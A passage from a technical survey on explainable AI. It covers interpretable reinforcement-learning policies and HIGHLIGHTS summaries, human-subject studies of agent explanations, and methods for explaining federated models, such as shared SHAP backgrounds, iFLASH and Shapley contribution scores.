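where $v_{\text{ball}}$ is the ball's vertical movement per step, so the paddle now aimed at where the ball would be five steps later. The model also halved the distance at which the paddle stopped adjusting, from eight pixels to four. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. Compared with VIPER's 769 nodes, the program loses a few points but puts its main idea in one line.

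Programs also become hard to read as they grow, so *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of four. The choice of programming language also matters. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that if a task needs loops and the language has none, training may produce a readable but suboptimal program.

### Raw images

Almost all these successes depend on a person or another system having already interpreted the screen. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong received the ball's position and speed and the paddle's movement, not pixels. Kohler and colleagues gave their policies lists of objects, as did Ahmed and colleagues, and *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) likewise assumes that another system has already extracted the objects. Even with object lists, none of Kohler and colleagues' small policies solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers, though some solved Pong,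 where it has 20.

Agents that learn from Atari screens commonly receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A tree could test whether a certain pixel is bright, but a ball may be anywhere on the screen, so the tree would need separate tests for each position. *ReShap* avoids this by using a neural network to compress the screen into 16 numbers, then fitting a tree to them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the networks they copied. But one path through a tree chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and nobody knows what these features represent. The printed trees are only three levels deep, while the reported returns are for the full trees.

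The unreadable part of the policy is now in the network that produces the tree's inputs. An object detector is a better choice for this network because its outputs have names, but a reader still can't tell from the tree why the detector missed a ghost.

### Showing the agent's most important moments

When no readable version of a policy exists, people can still watch the agent. Watching everything takes too long, and most of it is routine. A policy summary is a small set of short clips chosen to convey how the agent behaves in general. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, picks the states where the choice of action matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of importance:

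$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this score equals VIPER's weight, so the two states in the earlier example again score 0.1 and 20. As the agent plays in a simulator, HIGHLIGHTS keeps a summary with a fixed number of clips. When a new state scores higher than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, HIGHLIGHTS replaces that state's clip with one showing the new state and the moments just before and after it.

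A HIGHLIGHTS summary can be repetitive. Suppose it has room for two clips, and the agent meets two almost identical near-crashes that score 20 and 19 and a different situation that scores 8. HIGHLIGHTS shows both near-crashes. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one, so it can keep the higher-scoring near-crash and the different situation.

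Summaries that select states by importance can hide routine faults. An agent that loses 0.1 reward on each of 200 mistakes loses as much in total as one that loses 20 on a single mistake, but its mistakes would never appear in the summary. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents of very different ability can therefore look alike if they act similarly in their important states. To help people choose between agents, it proposes summarizing the situations in which the agents disagree.

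The importance scores come from the agent's own estimates, which is a more serious problem for safety. If an agent has never learned that a cliff is dangerous, it may value stepping forward and turning back equally. The state at the edge then gets a score of zero, and HIGHLIGHTS leaves out the moment a viewer most needs to see. An engineer can catch some of these cases by also selecting clips based on outcomes, such as sudden losses of reward, but only if the agent reaches the cliff during the recorded runs.

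A summary's usefulness also depends on what viewers infer from it. Some may expect the agent to repeat an action in similar-looking states, while others may infer a goal from the clips and predict actions that would serve it. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) simulated both kinds of viewer and found that they reconstructed the policy better from summaries designed for their own way of reasoning. HIGHLIGHTS does not adjust for how viewers reason or, as a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) points out, for what they already believe about the agent. It may give a very high score to a clip that teaches viewers nothing, such as one of a car braking at a red light.

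## Do explanations help people understand an agent?

Researchers have to test people to find out what viewers infer from a heatmap, a forecast or a set of clips. For a classifier, the test can be simple. A researcher shows participants an image and an explanation, asks whether the model's label is right, and checks their answers against the known label. An agent's actions have no such labels, so the researcher first has to decide what someone who understood the agent would know.

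### Predicting the next action

Most studies ask participants to predict the agent's next action, since researchers can find the right answer by running the policy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list several weaknesses of this test. Some actions are easy to guess. Researchers also can't use it to evaluate explanations that name the next action, because those give the answer away. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so a person could predict many of them without knowing what they are for.

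The user test in *ReShap* is an extreme example of a test that people can pass without understanding what the agent is doing. Fifty participants received a decision tree and the values of unnamed Ms. Pac-Man features, and worked out which action the tree would choose. They could answer all four questions correctly by comparing numbers, without learning whether the agent was chasing ghosts or running from them.

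Predicting an agent's behaviour is a better test of understanding when people have to weigh trade-offs in an unfamiliar situation. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) showed 39 participants demonstrations of two simulated robots and asked them to predict the robots' whole routes in new layouts. One robot delivered packages and had to choose between crossing mud and taking a longer route around it. To predict its route, participants had to work out how heavily the reward function penalised mud compared with extra steps.

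Of the 25 participants who had to explain their answers, 15 reasoned mainly about such costs and rewards. They predicted the routes better than most of the others, but they may have been better at this kind of puzzle anyway. Narayan mainly tested whether writing explanations or correcting wrong examples helps people learn a policy, and the data supported none of the six hypotheses. Narayan suggests that both exercises improved retention, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

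### Guessing the goal

In their 2025 study, Towers and colleagues asked about the goal directly, in a test they call goal identification. An agent learns to maximise its reward function, so researchers who train several agents on different reward functions know the right answer for each. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man:

- one gained a point for every dot it ate;
- one gained a point for every energy pill and every ghost it ate (a pill makes the ghosts edible for a while);
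- one gained half a point for every step it survived;
- one lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people online, showed them game screens with explanations, and asked them to pick the agent's goal from these four. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. The first kind was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. The second used temporal reward decomposition to forecast the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, shown in words and a chart. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next action, and the fourth was a SARFA heatmap of what most influenced that action.

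Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the goal. Guessing would give 25% correct answers. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident":

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
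| Expected future rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA heatmap | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers, guessing would usually give between 21% and 29%, so the last two explanations did no better than chance. Forty-four people got at least three of their four questions right with the videos, compared with five to nine people with the other explanations. Guessing would produce about five.

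People made different errors with different types of explanation. With videos, they mostly confused goals that lead to similar play. For example, they mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunted pills and ghosts about as often as they identified it correctly.

With the forecasts, people identified the dying agent 50.5% of the time but averaged only about 30% on the other three. The dying agent was the only one with negative rewards, so the minus sign alone was enough to identify its goal. Someone who used only that rule and guessed among the remaining goals would have scored 50% overall, well above the participants' 34.9%. The forecasts therefore contained useful information that many people missed. Towers and colleagues note that the forecasts were the most technical of the four explanations, since they require a basic idea of what a reward is.

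When the explanation named only the next action, people did well on the survival agent, identifying its goal correctly 46.5% of the time. But they chose survival for 36% of all questions with this explanation, whatever the true goal, so part of that success came from a habit of choosing survival. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die. *Grounding Insight* (2026) found other assumptions of this kind in 816 statements by people who had watched agents learn. These observers often mistook exploration, in which an agent tries out different actions, for randomness or a failure to learn.

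With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought the agent that was trying to die was trying to eat dots. One likely reason is that a heatmap shows what influences an action but not whether the agent is moving towards it or away from it. A highlighted ghost could mean the agent is fleeing ghosts, hunting them or trying to get caught. SARFA's heatmaps did help chess players in tests by Puri and colleagues, but the players only had to find a good move, not work out a goal.

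### Confidence without accuracy

People were confident in more than half of their answers based on the next action, but about 72% of those confident answers were wrong. The "very confident" answers were the least accurate, at 21%. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only for answers based on the videos, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

People's ratings of their own understanding were no better a guide to their accuracy. They rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the videos, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the sentences. They rated the forecasts lowest, although the forecasts came second for accuracy. People may partly have been rating how easy each explanation was to read. A sentence saying that the agent will move left is easy to read and perfectly faithful, but it reveals little about why. An explanation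 can therefore make people overconfident even when everything in it is true.

Towers and colleagues point to two earlier studies with similar results. Septon and colleagues asked participants to choose the better of two agents, and Huber and colleagues asked theirs to name the rewards an agent valued most. Participants in both studies performed poorly but felt confident.

The 2025 study used one well-known game and participants recruited online, who had no agent of their own to debug. Some said the task or the explanations confused them. The researchers tested comprehension at the start but did not check later whether participants were still paying attention. The agents also sometimes played badly, which could make any goal harder to recognise. Professional developers might read a reward forecast much better, so the exact percentages should not be applied to them.

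The study also had no group that saw only the game screen. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including one, and suggest that a description of the next action can sometimes serve the same purpose. By that standard, only the videos were clearly useful. They were also the explanation closest to watching the agent play. The study does not show whether a video chosen for its similarity to the current screen is better than ordinary footage.

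### When explanations helped

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) obtained a much better result with a different question in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Their agent learns a world model, which predicts how the world will change after each action. They added a second model that works backwards. When a user says what the agent should have done, this model generates an image of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do it.

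Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so participants could not rely much on common sense. In each scenario, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object after the robot was trained. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the failure. Thirty-seven participants, chosen at random, also saw, next to each snapshot, an image of what the robot had expected. Participants then identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

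| Change to the kitchen | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The group with explanations took no longer than the control group, and reported less mental effort and more satisfaction and trust. This comparison is stronger evidence of a benefit than a comparison with chance would be.

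The explanation also suited the question very well, because it showed the expected and actual scenes side by side, and finding the cause took little more than spotting the difference between them. Gyevnar and Towers warn that counterfactual explanations are hard to test in this way because they often contain the answer. Singh and colleagues had also deliberately trained the robots on a single fixed layout, so that one change would make them fail.

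A warehouse worker whose robot has stopped may need this kind of comparison. But the study did not test whether participants could then get the robot working or predict its behaviour elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the rise in trust is a good thing, since every robot the participants saw had failed.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also matched explanations to the questions people ask. They studied teams of agents, such as rescue robots, in which each agent acts on what it can observe. Their system answers questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. It uses "must" for conditions that always hold and "may" when the order of tasks is unclear from the records. In two user studies, people answered questions about the agents' behaviour more accurately with these explanations,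 and gave higher ratings for understanding and satisfaction.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, tested whether explanations help people predict what happens several steps ahead. Their eight participants were experienced strategy game players who averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. *CausalXRL* explains a given moment in a game with a graph whose arrows show how one quantity affects another. In one case, more barracks led to more archers, which led to fewer enemy heavy units. Participants got all eight predictions right with the graphs and four out of eight with SHAP values.

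Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. If both kinds of explanation were equally good, all four errors would still fall on the SHAP side about one time in 16. Participants could also look back at earlier moments only when they had SHAP values, so the two conditions differed in more than the kind of explanation. Even these experts sometimes needed help. One was puzzled by two kinds of unit that each reduced the other, until the experimenter explained that the agent was trading them off.

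### What evaluation still lacks

These results cannot be combined into a ranking of explanations, because the questions, agents and participants all differed. For example, the 53% score for goals and the 65% score for faults have different chance levels. Direct comparisons are rare. Of the 238 papers on explaining agents that Saulières examined, only 55 compared their method with another explanation method, and only 55 included a user study. That count predates most of the studies described here.

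Saulières calls for shared ways to compare methods and more varied measures suited to each type of explanation. Gyevnar and Towers add that the field lacks standard benchmarks, so even studies with objective measures are hard to compare. Researchers have also rarely explained sequences of actions, even though an agent's goal often becomes clear only over a sequence. Saulières counts only 13 works on sequences, compared with 90 on single actions and 176 on whole policies.

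The survey also recommends better user interfaces, which may matter as much as the explanation method. Many people in the study by Towers and colleagues missed the meaning of a minus sign, which a clearer display might have pointed out. Ratings of satisfaction and understanding can help designers improve an interface and see whether people would adopt it. To detect overconfidence, researchers also need to compare each person's ratings with the accuracy of their answers.

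In most of these tests, participants observe the agent. Gyevnar and Towers think explanations for people who work alongside agents are less developed, and propose measuring the team's results. Researchers could compare teams with and without explanations by how much work they complete, how long it takes, and how often a person and an agent get in each other's way or attempt the same job.

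## How can a federated model be explained when nobody holds all the data?

When federated training ends, the server has a finished model but no examples, because the data never left the clients. It cannot collect examples by running the model again, as an engineer usually can with a reinforcement learning agent. It can still compute plain gradients, which require only the model and the case being explained, or Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline such as a black image. But it lacks the background data that SHAP uses to fill in unknown features.

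Wang (2019), in *Interpret Federated Learning with Shapley Values*, saw no special difficulty when clients hold the same features for different people, since each client can run the model on complete inputs. A client can use its own records as the background data, but a client with different records will get a different explanation for the same case.

### One patient, three explanations

A linear model shows how large the difference can be. If feature i has weight $w_i$ and a value of $x_i$ in the case to explain, SHAP with independent filling gives it the weight times its distance from the background mean $m_i$:

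$$\phi_i = w_i \, (x_i - m_i)$$

Suppose the three hospitals from the earlier example, with 100, 300 and 600 records, have trained a model that scores risk as 0.02 × age + 0.01 × blood pressure. A patient aged 60 with a blood pressure of 150 gets a score of 2.7 at every hospital. The explanations are:

| Background data | Mean age | Mean pressure | Starting value | Attribution to age | Attribution to pressure |
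|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | 120 | 2.0 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Hospital B | 60 | 140 | 2.6 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Hospital C | 70 | 130 | 2.7 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| All records pooled | 64 | 132 | 2.6 | −0.08 | +0.18 |

The starting value and the attributions add up to 2.7 in every row, and each row is correct for a different comparison group. Hospital A's patients are mostly younger than this one, so age raises the score relative to theirs, while at Hospital C it lowers the score. A patient who moved from A to C would therefore get opposite explanations of how their age affects the score, even though neither the patient nor the model had changed.

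*Federated SHAP* (Ducange, Marcelloni and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for explanations. They should respect the privacy of the data owners, come close to what SHAP would give with all the data in one place, and be the same for everyone who uses the model. Local backgrounds fail the last requirement. They also don't help an outside clinic that uses the model but has no suitable records of its own.

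### Averaging the clients' explanations

The simplest remedy is to send the case to every client and average the attributions they return. Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues (2026) use this as the baseline in *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*. For the three hospitals, the plain average gives age an attribution of +0.07, while the pooled data give −0.08. The average has the wrong sign because Hospital A's 100 records count as much as Hospital C's 600.

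Weighting the hospitals by their record counts gives exactly −0.08 for age and +0.18 for pressure. This works for any model, including nonlinear ones. With independent filling, a SHAP attribution is the average of the attributions computed against each background record, so weighting each client's average by its number of records gives the average over all the records. In practice the match is only approximate, because clients use small samples of their data to save time.

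Averaging the clients' attributions requires every client to take part in each explanation and to see the case being explained. A patient may object to having their record sent to a dozen hospitals that have never treated them. The attributions the clients return can also reveal something about their own data.

Secure multi-party computation lets clients average their attributions without revealing their own figures to anyone, much as secure aggregation does for model updates. Bonsignori and colleagues note that an existing method of this kind greatly increases communication and that its designers tested it with only a few clients. Computing the attributions under encryption is harder still. Jetchev and Vuille, who designed *XorSHAP* to do this for decision trees, note that SHAP takes a lot of computation even on unencrypted data. Encryption also doesn't change the result, so if a plain average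 gives age the wrong sign, the encrypted average will too.

### A shared reference set

Everyone would get the same explanation if they all used the same background data. Ducange and colleagues build a shared background set by federated clustering. The server sends out a list of cluster centres, which are typical records such as "aged 70 with a blood pressure of 130". Each client works out how strongly each of its records belongs to each cluster and returns only summary statistics. The server combines these statistics to update the centres, and the process repeats until the centres stabilise. The final centres serve as the background data.

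With a single cluster, the centre would be the pooled mean, and SHAP would give the last row of the hospitals' table. Non-linear models need more centres. For example, if a model raised the risk score only for patients over 65, a background of one 64-year-old would suggest that nobody was at higher risk.

Clustering works poorly for images, because an average of many photographs looks like none of them. Blurring real images also has problems, because a slightly blurred X-ray may still be recognisable and a heavily blurred one makes a poor background. Ducange and colleagues instead have the clients jointly train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces synthetic images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They use the synthetic images as the background.

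Their reference sets produced attributions up to three times closer to those from the full training data than randomly generated backgrounds did on tabular data, and up to twice as close on images. These are best-case results against a weak baseline. The method still has a practical advantage over averaging, because the clients do no further work once the set exists. Bonsignori and colleagues object that giving the reference set to the server puts the clients' privacy at risk. Ducange and colleagues reply that the server receives only aggregated statistics, from which it cannot reconstruct individual records.

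### Training an explainer together

The clients can also use federated learning to train a network that produces the explanations. Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, in *Differentially Private FastSHAP for Federated Learning Model Explainability*, call their version FastSHAP++. The clients first train a surrogate that imitates the original model when some features are hidden. They then train an explainer network to output attributions φ that minimise

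$$\big( v(b) - v(0) - b^\top \phi \big)^2$$

Here b is a random choice of features to reveal, v(b) is the surrogate's output given only those features, and v(0) is its output given none. The attributions of the revealed features should add up to the change they cause in the output, v(b) − v(0). After training, anyone with a copy of the explainer can explain a case in a single pass, without sending the case to the clients.

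The researchers add differential privacy, which has to cover the original model, the surrogate and the explainer because all three learn from the clients' records. The privacy budgets are added together, so if each network has an ε of 1, the total is 3. One record could then raise the probability of some result about 20-fold, compared with 2.7-fold for a single network.

FastSHAP++ also measures something slightly different from the other remedies. When a feature is hidden, the surrogate estimates the original model's average output over records that share the visible features. This accounts for correlations between features, so even a feature that the original model ignores can receive credit. A bank that switched from averaged Kernel SHAP to FastSHAP++ might see its explanations change for this reason alone.

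### iFLASH: choosing which clients to believe

Plain averaging gives every client equal weight, even one with unsuitable data. iFLASH, the method Bonsignori and colleagues propose for aggregating SHAP explanations, lets the server favour some clients. Each client picks 32 to 40 varied records as its background data, explains the case with Kernel SHAP, and sends the server the attributions and two measures of quality.

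One measure is the model's F1 score on the client's own data. It combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The other measure is the faithfulness of the explanation. To calculate it, the client replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these falls and the attributions, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

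In a linear model, replacing a feature with a hospital's mean lowers the model's score by exactly that hospital's attribution. All three hospitals' explanations would therefore get a perfect 1 on this measure, even though they disagree about whether age raises the risk. The measure can detect an explanation that misdescribes the model, but it cannot show which hospital's patients make the best comparison.

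The researchers tried eight ways of combining the explanations on five tabular datasets. They divided three of the datasets (incomes, diamonds and dry beans) among 12 or 16 clients, and a Dutch census dataset among 50, 70 or 150. For these four, they varied how unevenly they spread the records. A US census dataset kept its natural division into 51 clients, one for each state or territory. The researchers compared the results with a central explainer that had access to all the data, which real federated learning would forbid.

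The table shows average ranks for faithfulness, where 1 is best, among 11 methods for the beans and nine for the Dutch census. The "top quarter" rule averages only the most faithful 25% of explanations for each case:

| Data | Top quarter | Weighted by faithfulness | Plain average | Central explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans, 12 clients, even | 1.6 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Beans, 12 clients, moderate skew | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
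| Beans, 12 clients, high skew | 2.7 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Dutch census, 70 clients, even | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Dutch census, 70 clients, moderate skew | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Dutch census, 70 clients, high skew | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

With 12 or 16 clients, the top-quarter rule was always more faithful than plain averaging. Weighting by F1 score hardly helped, probably because a client has one F1 score for all cases, while faithfulness varies from case to case. The top-quarter rule also beat the shared reference set of Ducange and colleagues on beans and diamonds, but the two were statistically tied on the simpler income data.

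The advantage shrank with more clients. Bonsignori and colleagues suggest that errors in individual explanations cancel out when there are many explanations. The absolute differences between the rules were small. Plain averaging performed best on the Dutch data with 70 clients and moderate skew, but that exception is hard to interpret because the model was poor there. Its macro F1 score, which counts both classes equally, was 0.45, compared with 0.83 when the data were evenly spread.

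The top-quarter rule usually beat a central explainer that had all the data. Bonsignori and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a client whose records resemble the case may explain it better than a general explainer can, and the second is that the rule picks the best clients for each case. The ranks fit the second reason better. On the bean data, the rule's lead over the central explainer was largest when the data was evenly spread, where no client is a specialist, and smallest with high skew, where specialists should help most.

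The comparison uses faithfulness both to select the clients and to score the result. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations from a dozen will raise the score even if the clients differ only by chance, and the central explainer did not benefit from any such selection. A fairer test would select clients by one measure and judge the result by another. The scores were also low in absolute terms. On the beans data, average faithfulness was negative for every method.

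Selecting clients case by case also makes explanations less consistent. If the rule picked Hospital A for one patient and Hospital C for a nearly identical one, the attribution to age could jump from +0.4 to −0.2. A shared reference set or an average weighted by record counts would work better for a regulator who wants to compare decisions. iFLASH is more useful for finding and discarding explanations that clearly fail to describe the model.

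### When clients hold different features

In vertical federated learning, an insurer might know a customer's age and claims while an online retailer knows the same customer's purchases. A detailed explanation could reveal one party's data to the other. In a linear model where age has a weight of 0.02 and a mean of 64, an attribution of −0.08 for age reveals that the customer is 60.

Wang treats all of the other party's features as one. The insurer, which Wang calls the host, computes a Shapley value for each of its own features and a single value for everything the retailer (the guest) contributes. For each combination of features, the host sets its own features to their true or reference values. It sends the guest either the customer's encrypted identifier, so that the guest uses its true values, or a special identifier, so that the guest uses reference values such as medians. The two parties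 then run the model together, and the host records the prediction.

Merging features also saves computation. Wang tested the method on census data with 12 features, treating three as the guest's. Merging those three into one reduced the number of combinations needed for an exact calculation from 4,096 to 1,024. Across 1,000 randomly chosen people, the host's features received nearly the same attributions as when all 12 were separate. This was also true when five features were merged.

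That agreement depends on the model. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when one host feature and two guest features all have their true values, and 0 otherwise. Treated separately, each feature gets 1/3 of the credit, so the guest's share is 2/3. Merging the guest's features leaves two players, and each gets 1/2. The host's feature gains credit because the guest's features now count as one. If the parties' features don't interact, merging doesn't change the host's credit.

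A merged score can also hide the information a customer needs most. If one of the retailer's features adds 3 to the customer's score and another subtracts 3, the merged feature gets 0 and looks irrelevant. An auditor could not tell from that 0 whether the retailer's data included a stand-in for race.

A customer who wants a different decision may find a counterfactual explanation more useful. It describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan". Bonsignori and colleagues list one method that produces counterfactuals for vertical splits, *EVFL* (2022). The parties have to cooperate because the easiest change for the customer may involve a feature that only the retailer holds.

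When clients hold the same features, they can train a counterfactual generator together. Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) did this in *Federated Behavioural Planes*, where each client trains the generator alongside the predictive model. On a diabetes dataset, 99.9% of the federated counterfactuals produced the intended change in the prediction, the same as with central training, compared with 87.6% when each client trained alone. They also lay closer to real records than the counterfactuals from clients that trained alone, but not as close as those from central training. Adding the generator did not reduce the model's accuracy.

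Counterfactuals partly avoid the background-data problem, because they compare a case with a nearby alternative instead of an average patient. But the model that generates them still has to learn from someone's data which alternatives are realistic. Fenoglio and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on one client's data, the generator's suggestions moved closer to that client's records. Two hospitals that fine-tuned their generators on their own records could therefore give the same patient different advice.

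### Tracing a decision to training data

Attributions and counterfactuals explain a decision by its input. An investigator may instead want to know which training records led the model to make it. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate how an output would change if one record had been missing from the training data, without retraining the model:

$$f_{-z}(x) - f(x) \approx \frac{1}{n} \, \nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

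Here n is the number of training records, ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output for case x, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on record z. Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the same weights. The more sharply this loss curves in a given direction, the less a single record shifts the weights in that direction.

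Suppose a model predicts the length of every hospital stay as the average of four past stays of 1, 2, 3 and 10 days, which is 4 days. With a loss of half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the longest stay is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula gives an estimated change in the prediction of −6/4 = −1.5 days if this record is removed. The true change is −2 days, since the other three stays average 2 days. With 400 records in the same proportions, removing one of the 10-day stays would change the prediction by about −0.015 days, and the estimate would be almost exact.

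A server can compute ∇f(x), the gradient of the model's output, from the model alone. To compute ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on a training record, it needs the record z, and the Hessian H depends on every record held by every client. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, see this as a conflict of purpose. Federated learning is supposed to prevent anyone from inferring the training data from the model, while influence functions and similar methods depend on linking the model to that data.

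Hatherley and colleagues call a federated medical model a "double black box" because doctors cannot follow its reasoning, and neither they nor the developers can inspect the data behind it. Suppose the model learns a false association from one hospital's mislabelled scans, and patients elsewhere receive the wrong treatment. Researchers could still study the model's input features and internal circuits, but they might be unable to trace the fault to that hospital. Hatherley and colleagues warn that developers might then have to redesign the model and withdraw it from every site.

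The clients could still, in principle, score their data without sharing records, because the pooled H is an average of their own matrices, weighted by their record counts. They would combine the necessary totals, and each would then score its own data in private. Accountability is the harder problem, because the hospital with the bad scans would have to search for them honestly and report what it found, and nobody outside could check. Influence estimates also assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which a deep network trained by federated averaging may not have done.

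### Can client scores take the place of influence?

Contribution scores measure how much each client helped the model, rather than which record affected a decision. The clients are the players in a Shapley calculation, and the payoff is the performance of the model that a group of them would produce. Retraining for every group would take too long, so the server usually reuses the updates from each round. It averages the updates of every possible group, tests the resulting models and adds up each client's Shapley values over the rounds. The number of groups per round doubles with each added client, from eight with three clients to 1,024 with ten. The server also has to see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

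Federations mainly want these contribution scores for dividing rewards among clients. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, tested whether the scores are stable enough for that use. They ran more than 20,000 federated trainings on four image datasets with three or five clients. They varied how unevenly the images were divided and used eight rules for combining the clients' updates, including FedAvg and variants that resist faulty clients. They treated each client's share of the images as its correct score.

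When the shares were very uneven, the scores were usually closer to the correct answer than an equal split. Individual clients' scores could still be far off. With FedAvg and two passes over the local data per round, the largest error for any client averaged about 13 percentage points on three of the datasets and 5 on the fourth. When the shares were nearly even, an equal split was more accurate than any of the scores.

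In extreme cases, switching the combining rule changed a client's share by about half of the total reward, although the clients, their data and the training objective stayed the same. Even FedAvg, which agreed with other rules more often than most, differed from them by up to 30% of the total. The differences were just as large when the data was evenly divided. Clients who knew this could keep arguing about which rule to adopt, since each would prefer the one that gave it the largest share.

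Size is a crude measure of a dataset's value, since 100 scans of a rare disease may help a model more than 10,000 ordinary ones. This weakens the comparison that treats size as the correct answer, but it does not affect the finding that the scores depend heavily on a technical setting.

A client can also raise its own score on purpose. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, using ten clients, three image datasets and three types of network. The client that normally ranked last rose to between second and seventh place by changing only its own training. Honest clients' scores also shifted. A standard defence that discards unusual updates almost never detected the manipulation.

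The manipulation was hard to detect from the model's accuracy, which rose in three of the nine combinations of dataset and network and fell by at most 4.4 percentage points in the others. In one case accuracy rose by seven points, so part of the higher score there may have been deserved. Scores that measure the effect of leaving one client out could be manipulated in the same way, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to the Shapley formula.

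Even a trustworthy and stable score would be a poor substitute for influence functions, because it measures a client's effect on overall performance. The hospital with the highest score may have had no effect on the decision under investigation. The server could instead use the model's output for one patient as the payoff. That would show which hospitals' updates raised or lowered that output, but it would not identify a record, and nobody has shown that such scores would be any more stable. An investigator could use them to decide which hospital should examine its records first.

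## Does federated training change the explanations, and can clients agree on one?

A shared set of background data lets every client compute the same explanation of a federated model. But that model may differ from one trained on the clients' pooled data. Averaging the clients' weights could make it rely on different features, even if its predictions are about as accurate.

Researchers have rarely measured whether federated training changes explanations. Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues (2024) reviewed 37 studies published between 2019 and April 2023 in *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and found only one that quantified the effect. Several others used explanations to improve training, for example by detecting malicious clients. Only nine of the 37 ran on a real network of clients. The field has grown since then. Of the 26 studies that Tunduny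 and Shibwabo reviewed, 11 appeared in 2024, but 15 used a single dataset.

The one exception in the earlier review was a 2021 study by Fiosina, who trained a network to predict the duration of taxi trips in the Brunswick region and explained it with six attribution methods, including LRP. According to Lopez-Ramos and colleagues, the clients' local models ranked the variables differently, but the aggregated attributions were consistent with those from a centralised model. The clients' differences seem to have largely cancelled out, at least on this task.

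### Federated and centralised models compared

Brain scans gave a very different result. In *Exploring Explainability in Federated Learning*, Fasano, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) trained one centralised model and 14 federated ones to estimate people's ages from scans, with 57 research sites as simulated clients. For nine of the federated models, each site kept its own scans, so some clients had only a narrow range of ages. For the other five, the researchers spread the ages evenly across clients. They ran Deep SHAP on 757 test scans and correlated each federated model's attributions with the centralised model's.

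The correlations averaged between 0.10 and 0.20 with evenly spread ages and were close to zero with the sites' own scans. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the federated models were also less accurate, and models that make different predictions should often have different explanations. The centralised model's average error was 3.34 years, compared with 4.32 for the best model trained on evenly spread ages and 5.81 for the best one trained on the sites' own scans.

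The comparison also lacks a control, because Fasano and colleagues trained only one centralised model. Two centralised models trained from different random weights might also disagree at this level of detail, since each attribution map has about 900,000 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels). Some pairs of federated models trained on evenly spread ages had correlations above 0.5, so the attributions aren't pure noise.

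They also checked whether the explanations made biological sense by dividing the brain into 68 regions and counting those whose attributions correlated with age. The centralised model had 55 such regions, and most models trained on the sites' own scans had 61 to 63. Fasano and colleagues suggest that some of these models captured ageing better than the centralised one. This is doubtful because those models predicted age less accurately, and a test comparing the correlations across models found no significant difference.

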